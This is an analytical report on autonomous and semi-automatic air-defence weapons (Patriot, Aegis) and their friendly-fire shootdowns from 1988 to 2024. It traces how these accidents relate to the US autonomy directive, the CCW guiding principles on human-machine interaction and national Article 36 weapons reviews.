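If principle (c) was a compromise, it was closer to the US position. In 2016 Meier had described a human-machine relationship that extended through development and use, and the principle refers to various stages of the weapon's life cycle. In 2018 the United States had argued that the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon and the operational context, and the principle lists both as factors. Supporters of human control got the statement that human-machine interaction "should ensure" lawful use, and they could still argue that only real control would do so.

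The compromise explanation is an inference from negotiating positions and wording, since no negotiator's account of the final bargaining directly supports it. It explains the choice of words better than the accidents do, but it doesn't explain why people had already linked safety to human-machine interaction. Research on automation, including studies of Patriot, explains that better. Drafts from August 2019 showing who proposed or struck out "control" would test the compromise explanation.

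### What could have come from the directive

The 2012 directive was in force throughout these talks, and American delegates repeatedly presented it as a model. The table compares the principles with the directive's rules, and the verdicts in it are inferences.

| Guiding principle | Nearest rule in the 2012 directive | Could it have come from there? |
|---|---|---|
| (b) People stay responsible for decisions | Commanders and operators must obey the law of war | Unlikely, because military law already required this |
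| (c) Interaction across the life cycle, suited to context | Human judgment; rules on interfaces, training and testing | Plausible in part, through American statements |
| (d) Accountability within a chain of command | Duties of commanders | Unlikely, for the same reason as (b) |
| (e) Legal determination for new weapons | Legal review before development and fielding | No, because the wording follows a 1977 treaty |
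| (f) Security, terrorism and proliferation | Anti-tamper mechanisms and information security | Plausible for security, weaker for the rest |
| (g) Risk assessment and mitigation | Realistic tests matched to the possible harm | Plausible, but ordinary safety engineering requires the same |

Principle (e) draws on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires weapons reviews. The United States has not joined the protocol.

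The remaining principles have no close counterpart in the directive. Under principle (h), states should consider how the new technologies could help them comply with the law. The United States had submitted a paper on humanitarian benefits in 2018, so American diplomacy may have influenced that principle even if the directive was not its source. The others include advice against describing machines as if they were people, and protection for peaceful uses of the technology.

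The clearest omission from the principles is the directive's three interface requirements, which cover understandable controls, feedback and procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements address the failures of 1988 and 2003 more directly than anything in the principles. A year earlier, the United States had argued that setting international standards for human-machine interaction was impractical because technology would soon make them obsolete. That position would have made it hard for the United States to press for its own rules as a standard.

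### What states made of the principles in 2020

The Group asked states to comment on how the principles should work in practice. In *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), the United States proposed that the Group conclude, under principle (c), that weapons should work as engineers expect, that trained people should understand them, and that interfaces should meet the three requirements, which it copied almost word for word from the directive. A footnote cites the 2018 paper.

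The documents connect Patriot's accidents to principle (c), but only weakly. In 2018 the US government linked the accidents to the directive's training rules, and in 2020 it offered those rules, along with the interface requirements, as the practical meaning of principle (c). However, the 2020 commentary does not name any accident. It was a national proposal, and the principles' text did not change.

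The United States proposed another test that applies closely to a Patriot crew. Whether a commander may rely on a machine's assessment of a target would depend on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, how the commander weighs the assessment against other information, and how urgent the decision is. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a wrong classification and little time to check it. Under this test, urgency counts in favour of relying on the machine, although it also keeps a crew from checking the machine's assessment.

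The commentary lists warnings to civil air traffic among possible precautions. The Vincennes's crew sent radio warnings, but the airliner kept coming. A warning helps only if its recipient hears it and knows it is meant for him. Under principle (d), the United States suggested procedures for reporting and investigating incidents that may have been unlawful. Those procedures usually wouldn't cover a friendly shootdown, even if it exposed a fault that could later kill civilians.

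The United States' *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020) added, on principle (g), that risk assessments can help train commanders and operators because they show what a weapon does and what its limits are. This information would have been useful to Patriot crews in 2003, provided it reached them.

Researchers were meanwhile defining "interaction" in more detail. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin 2020), a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), set out practical elements of human control. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2022), described three ways to control an autonomous weapon that were widely accepted by then: limits on the weapon, limits on its surroundings, and interaction between people and the machine during use. It treated the interface as the physical connection between operator and weapon, which helps operators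 keep track of a situation. This description comes close to the problem with the Aegis displays, but it appeared three years after the principles.

Some governments continued to work on good practices. Under a proposal published by the United Nations (2022), states would apply its principles at every stage from a weapon's design to its use. The proposal was offered as a basis for further discussion, not as a treaty text.

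### A draft text, and two more years

In 2023 the CCW's parties told the Group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its legal nature (United Nations, 2025). The Group worked from a "rolling text" that its chair revised during the talks, and it used the December 2025 version as the basis for its March 2026 session. Support for opening negotiations on that text rose from over 40 states to over 70 during the week, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF (2026).

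The dispute over terms led to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It combines "judgement" and "control", the words principle (c) had avoided, and "context-appropriate" keeps the American idea that the right level varies. Governments could accept the phrase for opposite reasons. This supports the explanation that the 2019 wording was a compromise, since the Group later settled the same disagreement in much the same way.

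At consultations early in 2026, some participants complained that the draft had lost agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, Reaching Critical Will reported. One delegation wanted to ban both unpredictable weapons and those that don't allow enough control. The lost words matter to the accidents' legacy because testing should establish reliability and predictability, and "traceable feedback" was the directive's rule that best fitted the Vincennes's changed track number. But a diplomat may use traceability to mean finding out afterwards who made a decision, which would help an operator less during an attack.

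The Group's chair told the committee preparing for the review conference that the Group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye put on record an understanding about the set of elements as a condition for joining consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. Ahead of the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among the more than 70 states ready to negotiate.

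The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a legally binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press, which drew on Reuters. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure had already led to the cancellation of several formal meetings. Talks ran past 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November before the parties agreed on a compromise.

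Under that agreement, a group of governmental experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not given a clear mandate to negotiate one, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee resolution the month before. Such a majority can pass a General Assembly resolution, but a single state can still block a decision in the CCW.

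For operators, what the experts put in the text may matter as much as whether it is binding. A binding protocol that repeated principle (c) would require states to ensure lawful use, but not to show that crews can tell which mode a weapon is in. A voluntary text that included the interface rules the United States proposed in 2020 would address mode confusion, but states could ignore it. The Pentagon has been ordered to update the directive those rules came from, so the American position could change before the experts finish in 2028.

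## How do national weapons reviews examine the operator?

Whatever the experts in Geneva produce by 2028, each state will have to apply it to its own weapons, mainly through weapons reviews. Rain Liivoja, a law professor who has attended the Geneva talks as a delegate, argues in the *AWS Legal Review Series* of Articles of War, a West Point publication, that new rules on autonomous weapons would have a negligible effect without effective reviews at home. The traditional review examines the weapon, but the shootdowns of 1988 and 2003 depended heavily on what the crews knew, saw and assumed.

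### Who has to review, and why

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would "in some or all circumstances" break international law. More than 170 states are party to the protocol, according to Buchan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*. They must review weapons in peacetime as well as in war, against all the international law that binds them.

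The protocol doesn't prescribe a procedure for the review. A standing committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser can carry it out. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field could review a weapon that uses AI, because the commander would lack the technical knowledge and couldn't easily consult the people who have it.

Lawyers disagree about whether the duty to review new weapons also binds states that stayed out of the protocol. Customary law binds states without a treaty, but it comes from what they do and believe they must do. When nearly all states have joined a treaty, it is hard to tell whether they are following custom or the treaty. Buchan finds some support for a customary rule in the protocol's wide membership and in an 1868 declaration that contained a review duty. But he also cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new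 weapons, so most parties probably ignore the duty. And the United States and Israel, the only non-parties known to carry out reviews, do not accept that custom obliges them to.

The Pentagon's law of war manual describes American weapons reviews as department policy, and the United States told the Geneva group that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. It still has a practical reason to conduct reviews, because other treaties and customary rules limit which weapons it may use, and the department needs to check whether a purchase would break them. This reason is an inference, but Israel makes a similar argument explicitly, calling reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful weapons.

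Buchan thinks the United States has a greater legal duty to review weapons than it admits. Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which it has joined, obliges states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the law of war. In his view, a state can't do that without reviewing a weapon before fielding it, although this duty doesn't cover the weapon's development. If he is right, the Pentagon's review before fielding is legally required, but its earlier review is a policy it could drop.

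### The directive's two legal reviews

Both versions of Directive 3000.09 require two legal reviews of any weapon that needs senior review. Lawyers must complete a preliminary review before formal development. In the 2023 text, major programmes enter formal development at "Milestone B", a decision point in the Pentagon's buying process, and other programmes enter it after the preliminary design review. At that point the lawyers have a design and a test plan, and probably few results from trials with crews. They must complete the full review before fielding, which under the 2023 glossary includes putting a prototype into operational use.

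Supervised air defences are mostly exempt from senior review, and so from this two-stage procedure, but the services' general duty to conduct legal reviews still covers them. In 2023 the Department of Defense extended that duty to modifications, so an upgrade like the one that let Patriot intercept ballistic missiles would now need a legal review even if it needed no approval from senior officials. Under the 2012 wording, a review "should ensure consistency" with the law, whereas since 2023 it "must address consistency" with the law. The duty is now firmer, but a lawyer can address consistency without establishing it.

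The directive deals with the operator in other clauses. The services must follow its rules on controls, training and doctrine for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, but three senior officials verify the results only for weapons that need senior review. The same officials receive the lawyers' conclusion as a separate item on their list, but the directive doesn't require the lawyers to base it on the evidence about the crew. For an exempt weapon, these officials don't review the two together, and the service decides how far its lawyers look into training and displays.

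### What a traditional review would have missed

Colonel Damian Copeland, who directs operations and international law for the Australian Defence Force, describes the usual method in the same Articles of War series. The reviewer first decides whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare. The reviewer then checks whether any treaty or customary rule specifically prohibits or restricts it, and whether it breaks the general bans on unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate effects. Last, the reviewer applies any limits that national policy adds.

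Patriot would almost certainly have passed such a review in 2003. No treaty bans guided interceptors, and the PAC-3 missile destroys one object by hitting it, so it is unlikely to violate the general bans on indiscriminate weapons and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. A reviewer could have established all this without learning that the computer sometimes mistook aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, or that an order to ready the launchers would make them fire if the system was in automatic mode. Aegis would have passed as easily, even if the reviewer never noticed that its large screens did not show altitude.

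A weapons review is meant to establish whether a weapon can be used lawfully, and it leaves responsibility for actual use with commanders and the people who fire. It therefore reasonably focuses on the weapon's normal or expected use and usually does not apply the targeting rules. Those rules require an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions.

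Because the law of war barely covers friendly fire, a lawyer who wanted to restrict Patriot for endangering allied pilots would have had to rely mostly on national policy, the last of the four steps.

### Should the review cover the crew?

The case for including the crew in a weapons review starts with the wording of Article 36. A weapon may be lawful in general but unlawful in some circumstances, so the reviewer has to consider the circumstances. Copeland adds that the legal risk of autonomous weapons comes less from what they are than from how people use them. When software selects targets, a reviewer can test whether it follows the targeting rules before anyone goes to war. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, likewise treats targeting law as a guide for judging AI systems.

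The operator becomes part of the review when a reviewer approves an automatic mode because a person can stop a wrong engagement. The approval then depends on a factual claim that this person will notice the error, understand it and have time to act. Patriot crews in 2003 could not reliably do any of this. A reviewer who asks for evidence about the missile's accuracy but not about the operator's performance has left the weaker part of the case unexamined.

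On the other hand, people can misuse any weapon, and a rifle doesn't become unlawful because an army trains its soldiers badly. If poor training counted against a weapon's legality, reviewers could not give a lasting answer about any weapon. Safety offices, training commands and operational testers already deal with crews, and they know more about displays than lawyers do. Legal approval of a console design could even weaken scrutiny if testers assumed the lawyers had already checked it.

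A more serious objection is that crews rotate, and the traffic overhead and the rules of engagement change, after a review is finished. In 2003 commanders put launchers on standby within days of the Tornado shootdown, and no review at the time of purchase could have examined that order. Sanders and Cavdarski's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (Articles of War, 2024) lists as unsolved problems where a weapons review ends and legal advice to commanders during operations begins, and how much context a reviewer needs.

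The objection about expertise is weaker, because reviewers already depend on other people's knowledge. Buchan writes that they need not be specialists but must understand a weapon well enough to interpret its test results and likely effects. He quotes the Red Cross's 2006 guide to reviews, which calls for a wide range of expertise, including legal, military, health, arms technology and environmental experts. The guide doesn't name human-factors specialists, who study how people and equipment work together, but it would allow them.

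Both sides could accept a division of labour in which testers judge the crew and the display, and the lawyer bases the legal conclusion on their findings. The lawyer would have to know whether ordinary crews using the display had stopped wrong engagements in realistic trials, and limit the approval if they had not. This wouldn't solve the problem of timing, but it would give commanders a record of the conditions under which the approval holds.

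The lawyer has no agreed legal standard to apply. SIPRI (2021) reported that a central dispute among states and experts was what type and degree of human-machine interaction the law of war requires. In 2023 the Geneva group agreed by consensus that reviews should consider technical performance, intended use, and the possible tasks and types of targets. The list omits operators, training and displays, but it is explicitly open-ended, and "intended use" could include the people who will use the weapon.

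### What states say they do

Few states publish enough about their weapons reviews to allow a comparison. The table draws on the American directive and on accounts by officials who work on reviews in Australia and the Netherlands.

| State | Basis | Evidence about operators | Evidence from testing | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy | Understandable controls, trained operators and periodic review of doctrine, for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon; senior officials verify these, apart from the legal review, only for weapons that need senior review | Realistic trials, also checked apart from the legal review | The directive |
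| Australia | Treaty duty | The right level of human control; who is responsible | Performance data and realistic scenarios | An outline of the internal guide |
| Netherlands | Treaty duty | No specific rule in the official's account | No specific rule in the official's account | Most opinions, some with redactions |

Australia has gone furthest towards examining how a weapon will behave in use. Its revised guide adds a "functional review" for autonomous weapons. Copeland said in March 2024 that the country's armed forces would try out the review over the next 12 to 24 months. The reviewer identifies each targeting function the software performs, the rules that govern it and the setting it will operate in. The next step is to obtain performance data and analyse the legal risk, using scenarios that vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation. The reviewer also determines how much human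 control the weapon needs to be lawful, and checks for problems with reliability, predictability and explainability.

A functional review of Patriot could have exposed its misclassification of aircraft if the scenarios had included friendly and civil traffic. It would have been less useful for the Vincennes shootdown, which killed 290 civilians, because the method concentrates on whether software can perform targeting functions, and the crew had used Aegis in a way that left those functions to people. A poor display on a semi-autonomous system could therefore escape both functional and traditional reviews, and extending reviews only to autonomy would leave out the circumstances of the Vincennes accident.

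The Dutch system is older and more open. The Netherlands set up an advisory commission on weapons in 1978. According to an Articles of War essay by J.F.R. Boddens Hosang, the commission's secretary and the defence ministry's head of international law, the ministry treated the commission's opinions as sensitive until 2019. It then reviewed the old opinions, decided in 2020 to release almost all of them, and has since published new ones whenever possible. The commission reviews the forces' possession of a weapon, not its use in a particular operation. It also used to consider health and safety risks to the soldiers who handle a weapon, but a separate process now does that. Health and safety is a different subject from confusing controls, but the change followed the same logic as the argument for leaving questions about operators to other offices.

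Less is clear about Britain's reviews. Its statements in Geneva about human judgment and accountability don't establish what British reviewers ask to see. Liivoja credits Britain and Australia with convening expert meetings where states discuss their reviews. Switzerland and the Netherlands explained the process and benefits of reviews in a joint 2017 paper. Liivoja also reports that Estonia and Finland have formalised their review procedures and that France has issued instructions to its reviewers.

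The directive and the published accounts of the Australian and Dutch systems do not cite a past accident as a reason for any part of a legal review. The United States did bring up Patriot in Geneva in 2018, but to explain its training rules. The Dutch opinions would be the best place to look for an exception, because they are actual reviews that outsiders can read.

Elsewhere, even a detailed procedure is weak evidence of what reviewers do, because international law doesn't require states to publish their reviews. Boddens Hosang lists national security, commercial secrets and the wishes of other governments as the usual reasons for withholding them. Those wishes include American export restrictions, so even the Netherlands might withhold its opinion on an American air defence system.

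States have been more willing to talk to one another. Britain, Sweden, Switzerland, Norway and the United States were among eight countries represented at a meeting in Sydney in April 2024. The meeting's report, summarised by barnoldlaw (2024) on the legal blog *Weapons*, calls the practice of legal review "far from universal". Government experts presented their national practices again in Geneva in March 2025, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). These meetings help states that want to improve, but officials describing their own country's procedure to colleagues have little reason to dwell on reviews that were late, thin or skipped.

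For *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) interviewed government officials and other experts and held a closed workshop on how armed forces buy AI. They also found that it "remains difficult to establish" how states carry out their commitments to responsible military AI within faster buying processes. Their advice is still relevant to the operator. They recommend that states write testable requirements before asking for bids, keep their own capacity to check suppliers' claims, and publish what a supplier must show, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and test protocols.

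The procurement contract determines what evidence a legal reviewer will have. According to a SIPRI (2026) summary of the research, states specify human-machine interaction, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance all during procurement. If the contract requires data only on the interceptor's hit rate, the reviewer will have no data on how operators perform. Ding blamed Patriot's failures partly on contracts that left testing with real operators until the end, and a legal review that started after that point would have had the same gap in its evidence.

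### A hypothetical review

Suppose a party to the protocol wants to buy a ground-based air defence system to protect an air base near a civil air route. Like Patriot, the system has semi-automatic and automatic modes. Crews can switch on the automatic mode separately for ballistic missiles and for aircraft.

The first steps of the review are quick, because no treaty bans the interceptor and it can be aimed at a single object. The harder questions come from combining Copeland's functional review with the investigations of the 1988 Vincennes and 2003 Patriot shootdowns. The table is illustrative and doesn't reproduce any state's checklist.

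| Question | Evidence needed | Restriction if the evidence is poor |
|---|---|---|
| What does the software wrongly label as hostile? | Trials with civil and friendly traffic, including aircraft with failed transponders | No automatic fire at aircraft while civil flights are in range |
| Can nearby radars create false tracks? | Trials with several batteries operating together | A minimum distance between radars, or semi-automatic mode only |
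| Do crews know the current mode and what the next order will do? | Trials in which crews predict the system's response before they give the order | No automatic mode until the display or the order changes |
| Does the display show what a person needs to doubt a label, such as a climb or descent? | Trials in semi-automatic mode with ambiguous aircraft | A second officer must check the raw data before firing |
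| How often do operators stop a wrong engagement in time? | Unscripted trials with ordinary crews | The approval can't count the operator as a safeguard |
| Which changes would reopen the review? | A list of the software, interceptors, missions and airspace that the review assumed | The approval lapses when one of them changes |

Some arithmetic shows why the answer depends on the circumstances. Suppose trials find that the software labels 99 per cent of attacking aircraft as hostile, and gives the same label to one in 1,000 other aircraft by mistake. The share of hostile labels that are wrong is

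(others × 0.001) ÷ (others × 0.001 + attackers × 0.99)

In a raid by 50 attackers, with 10 other aircraft in range, the share of wrong labels is 0.01 ÷ 49.51, or about 1 in 5,000. Over a quiet month with one attacker and 5,000 other flights, the same software's share of wrong labels is 5 ÷ 5.99, or about five in six. A reviewer could reasonably approve automatic fire during the raid and forbid it during the quiet month. The phrase "in some or all circumstances" allows this kind of result.

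The operator changes these figures. If operators stop 40 per cent of the wrong engagements in the quiet month and never block a right one, three wrong engagements remain for each right one. If they stop 90 per cent, about a third of the remaining engagements are still wrong. Only trials of real crews can show the reviewer how many wrong engagements operators stop, and a trial would overstate this if the crew knew the script. The operator must also have information separate from the computer's label to check it against. If he sees only the label, as the crew that shot down the Tornado more or less did, he will repeat the computer's mistakes.

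International law sets no percentage at which an automatic mode becomes unlawful, so the reviewer would still have to make a judgment, and two honest reviewers might disagree. Sanders and Copeland argued in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) that a review can restrict a weapon to circumstances in which it complies with the law predictably and reliably. Here the likely result would be approval of three uses with different conditions:

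- Semi-automatic mode, if crews can question a label with the information on their screens.
- Automatic mode against ballistic missiles, if the trials with several radars were clean and crews understood that readying a launcher could fire it.
- Automatic mode against aircraft, only during a massed attack and with civil flights grounded or diverted.

These conditions would have changed the three shootdowns to different degrees. The rule on semi-automatic mode addresses the Vincennes case, although a crew convinced of a threat might have misread a better display too. The warning about readying launchers covers the order that preceded the F/A-18 shootdown. The Tornado is the least certain case, because the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which the three approvals don't mention. A careful reviewer would add that target type after the first trials with friendly traffic, but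 a hurried one might not.

The review would also need to continue after the state buys the weapon. Copeland proposes a governance stage, in which the state keeps checking a weapon's legality while its forces use it. This would make someone responsible for noticing when commanders combine untested settings or when the air route moves. It would also require the reviewer to pass the restrictions on to operators. Restrictions that stay in a classified legal opinion can't help operators, just as the Army's test findings didn't help the Patriot crews who never received them.

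## Have mistaken shootdowns continued under the new rules?

Mistaken shootdowns have continued. In December 2024, almost two years after the Pentagon revised the directive, the US Navy's Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter. The Army had meanwhile reformed Patriot, but only some of the results lasted.

### What the Army changed in Patriot

Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system could be wrong. The Army also added people to oversee the decision to engage, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught trainees to query the system to check its classification of a track. That skill might have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado, if they had time to use it.

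Under the strictest safeguard, the Air Force had to approve any Patriot shot. This rule dated from the F/A-18 shootdown and was still in force in January 2017. It puts the decision with someone who can see more of the sky than a battery can. But ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to ask permission, and Hawley doesn't explain how the services would manage in a heavy missile attack. He wants them to keep the automatic mode because he considers it necessary against large salvos, and he warns that crews who trust it too little can also fail.

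Other reforms were shallow. The Army mostly added new material to old courses, without substantially lengthening training or adopting the new methods that specialists had recommended. It still moved soldiers to other jobs before they had become proficient at managing an air battle.

The directive had been in force for four years by then, and its training rules covered Patriot. If Hawley is right, the Army hadn't achieved the purpose of those rules. But the directive sets no minimum for training time or experience, so the Army could still have complied with it. Hawley's evidence stops in 2017, so the crews who fought in 2026 may have been better or worse prepared.

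Hawley describes an earlier undefined standard that failed. For about twenty years, he writes, air and missile defences operated under a legal requirement for "positive human control", which officials considered satisfied if there was "a warm body" at the console. The statute he cites covers strategic defences against ballistic missiles early in their flight, so the parallel with Patriot is loose. But his point about how officials treat a vague rule applies equally to "appropriate levels of human judgment".

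He also found that the Pentagon still left most serious evaluation until a design was nearly complete. *Machine Failing* quotes him on an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings." The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. The directive's interface rule sets a standard for the controls but no deadline for soldiers to try them.

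### The Gettysburg

The Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement had been attacking ships with drones and missiles. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025 with many conclusions redacted. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe its contents in detail.

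At about 5 p.m. on 21 December 2024, the Truman began its first strikes on Houthi targets. The Gettysburg had not helped plan them. An hour later the ships and aircraft lost Link 16, the network they use to share their positions and tracks, and it stayed down until just after nine. The Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised Captain Justin Hodges of the Gettysburg, who called his superiors to voice concern.

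As the jets returned, the Gettysburg reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and an early-warning aircraft overhead was having radar trouble. A new shift had taken over in the cruiser's combat information center, according to The Washington Times (2025). The crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed, but two F/A-18 Super Hornets were still in the air, and the ship's screens showed them as "unknown". The crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles, as The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports.

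At 11:25 p.m. GMT, already 22 December in the Red Sea, the cruiser fired an SM-2 interceptor at one of the jets. The jet's two crew members thought the missile was chasing a drone until it turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. About a minute later the cruiser fired at the other jet, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire at it.

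Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's lawyer noticed the symbols for friendly aircraft on a contact the crew had labelled a cruise missile, but the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. None of the four aviators was seriously hurt, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which should have identified the jets, had been failing for weeks. It sometimes showed out-of-date replies, omitted encrypted military ones, or failed to match replies to the radar picture that the ships shared. Nobody had properly reported this up the chain of command, and the people on watch that night didn't know that IFF wasn't working. A Navy officer told reporters that the problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and that the service had found it across its ships.

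Specialists also knew about other Patriot faults that operators didn't, including the one behind the Tornado shootdown. *Machine Failing* describes an earlier example from the 1991 Gulf War, when a timing error made a battery miss a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. The error grew the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists had already written a software patch but hadn't treated it as urgent, because they doubted that crews would run the computer for that long.

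The strike group had also trained little together. The Gettysburg had operated with it on only seven of the previous 45 days. An official in the group told investigators that their joint exercises were a matter of ticking off a list, and that "we never got the chance to say 'that does not work'". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little integrated training, too little "forceful backup" (people challenging a doubtful decision) on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. This list omits the faulty equipment.

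Investigators still held the captain responsible. They called his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Task & Purpose) and added that action at several levels could have prevented it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the accumulated risk from poor equipment and limited proficiency. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times reports that he had finished a standard two-year tour.

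The phrase "decision to engage" suggests that a person authorised the shots, as on the Vincennes. The published accounts don't specify the Aegis mode, so this is an inference. The table compares the findings with the 2023 directive, and its verdicts are also inferences.

| What investigators found | Nearest rule in the directive | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The watch didn't know that IFF was failing | Transparent feedback on system status | Unmet, if IFF counts as part of the weapon system |
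| An IFF software problem affected many ships | Realistic testing and monitoring after fielding | Probably unmet, though it is unclear when the Navy first knew |
| The crew wrongly believed that IFF and Link 16 were working | Training on the system's limits in realistic conditions | Unmet |
| The cruiser and carrier had rarely trained together | None on training between units | Absent |
| Link 16 had repeated outages | None on a shared air picture | Absent |
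| Nobody reported the IFF faults properly | Data collection after fielding | Mostly absent |
| The captain decided to engage | Appropriate human judgment | Met on paper, though he was badly informed |
| No cease-fire order came for almost five minutes | Ability of supervisors to stop an autonomous engagement | Irrelevant if a person authorised each shot |

The problems in the IFF and Link 16 rows were also the Defense Science Board's two main complaints about the Patriot shootdowns. The directive left them to other policies, which hadn't solved them by 2024. A service could therefore have followed the directive closely and still sent a ship to sea with the weaknesses that mattered most that night.

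The feedback rule is a more direct test of the directive. Following it required no new technology, only a clear warning to the watch that IFF was unreliable, or a proper handover from sailors who knew. Either would have given the crew a reason to doubt the "unknown" label. They might still have fired, because they were expecting cruise missiles, but The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" available to them suggested friendly aircraft.

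The shootdown also complicates the usual contrast between the Navy and the Army. Scharre had presented Aegis crews, whose experienced captains control the system's automation, as a better model than Patriot crews. Hawley had listed aircraft carrier flight decks among the organisations that stay reliable under pressure. The Gettysburg's captain had the authority that Scharre valued, but he had an inaccurate picture of the airspace. On the same deployment, the Truman lost another jet when an arresting cable failed on its deck, and the Navy's summary cites inadequate maintenance, too few sailors and insufficient training. Good practices can evidently lapse during a long deployment under fire.

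The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. Investigators also recommended sending the report to dozens of units. These remedies are larger than the display changes Crowe proposed in 1988, but the public can't judge their effect because the Navy has published no test results for the corrected software.

### Cases from the war with Iran

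The United States and Israel began military operations against Iran on 28 February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists 81 American aircraft reported lost or damaged and attributes only three of them, all F-15E fighters, to friendly fire.

Three US F-15s went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, and all six crew members survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" but did not name a weapon. Before the cause was known, New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* compared the incident with the 2003 Patriot shootdowns.

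Later reports suggested that a piloted aircraft shot down the F-15s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the matter, and The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that one Kuwaiti pilot had fired three missiles. Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026) describes an Iranian television interview in which pilots claimed that their raid had caused the confusion. No official finding has confirmed any of this. If the press reports are right, the directive is irrelevant because a pilot chose the targets and because it doesn't bind Kuwait.

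An explosion involving a Patriot injured 32 civilians in Bahrain on 9 March. The US military first said that an Iranian drone had struck the neighbourhood. Twelve days later, Bahrain acknowledged that a Patriot had helped intercept a drone over the area (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, 2026). In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) judged with "moderate-to-high confidence" that the interceptor was American-operated, and noted that there was no debris from an Iranian drone.

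Missing debris doesn't prove that there was no drone, and nobody has shown that the battery misidentified its target. By Bahrain's account, the crew hit their intended target and civilians below were harmed. If so, the rules on interfaces and operator training would have little bearing on what happened. The closest rule is the 2023 condition on risks to non-targets, but it doesn't apply to a Patriot defending a crewed site, which is exempt from senior review.

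### What a handful of cases can't show

A war without a Patriot fratricide would be only modest evidence that the Army's reforms worked. Suppose that a war like the one in 2003 would produce an average of two Patriot fratricides without the reforms and one with them, and that fratricides happen independently. The chance of a war with none would be about 14 per cent (e^−2) without the reforms and about 37 per cent (e^−1) with them, or only 2.7 times as high. Even that estimate depends on an average guessed from a single war. Similarly, one Aegis shootdown in 2024 is too little evidence to show that the Navy's crews have become worse.

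Both systems are also older than the directive. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984, and Aegis was at sea before the Vincennes shootdown. Design rules can do little for a weapon designed decades earlier, except when a service modifies it. A new system that went through the whole process would be a fairer test, but the Pentagon doesn't publish its senior reviews, so outsiders would struggle to identify one.

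Accidents that destroy something are also more likely to become public. It came out that the Gettysburg had targeted a third jet because investigators were examining the loss of another. Misses are sometimes reported too. In February 2024, a German frigate fired two SM-2s at an American MQ-9 drone in the Red Sea and missed (Sprenger, 2024, *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*). But the Congressional Research Service does not list individual causes for the 45 MQ-9s lost in the war with Iran, and it warns that classification and disputed attribution may change its figures.

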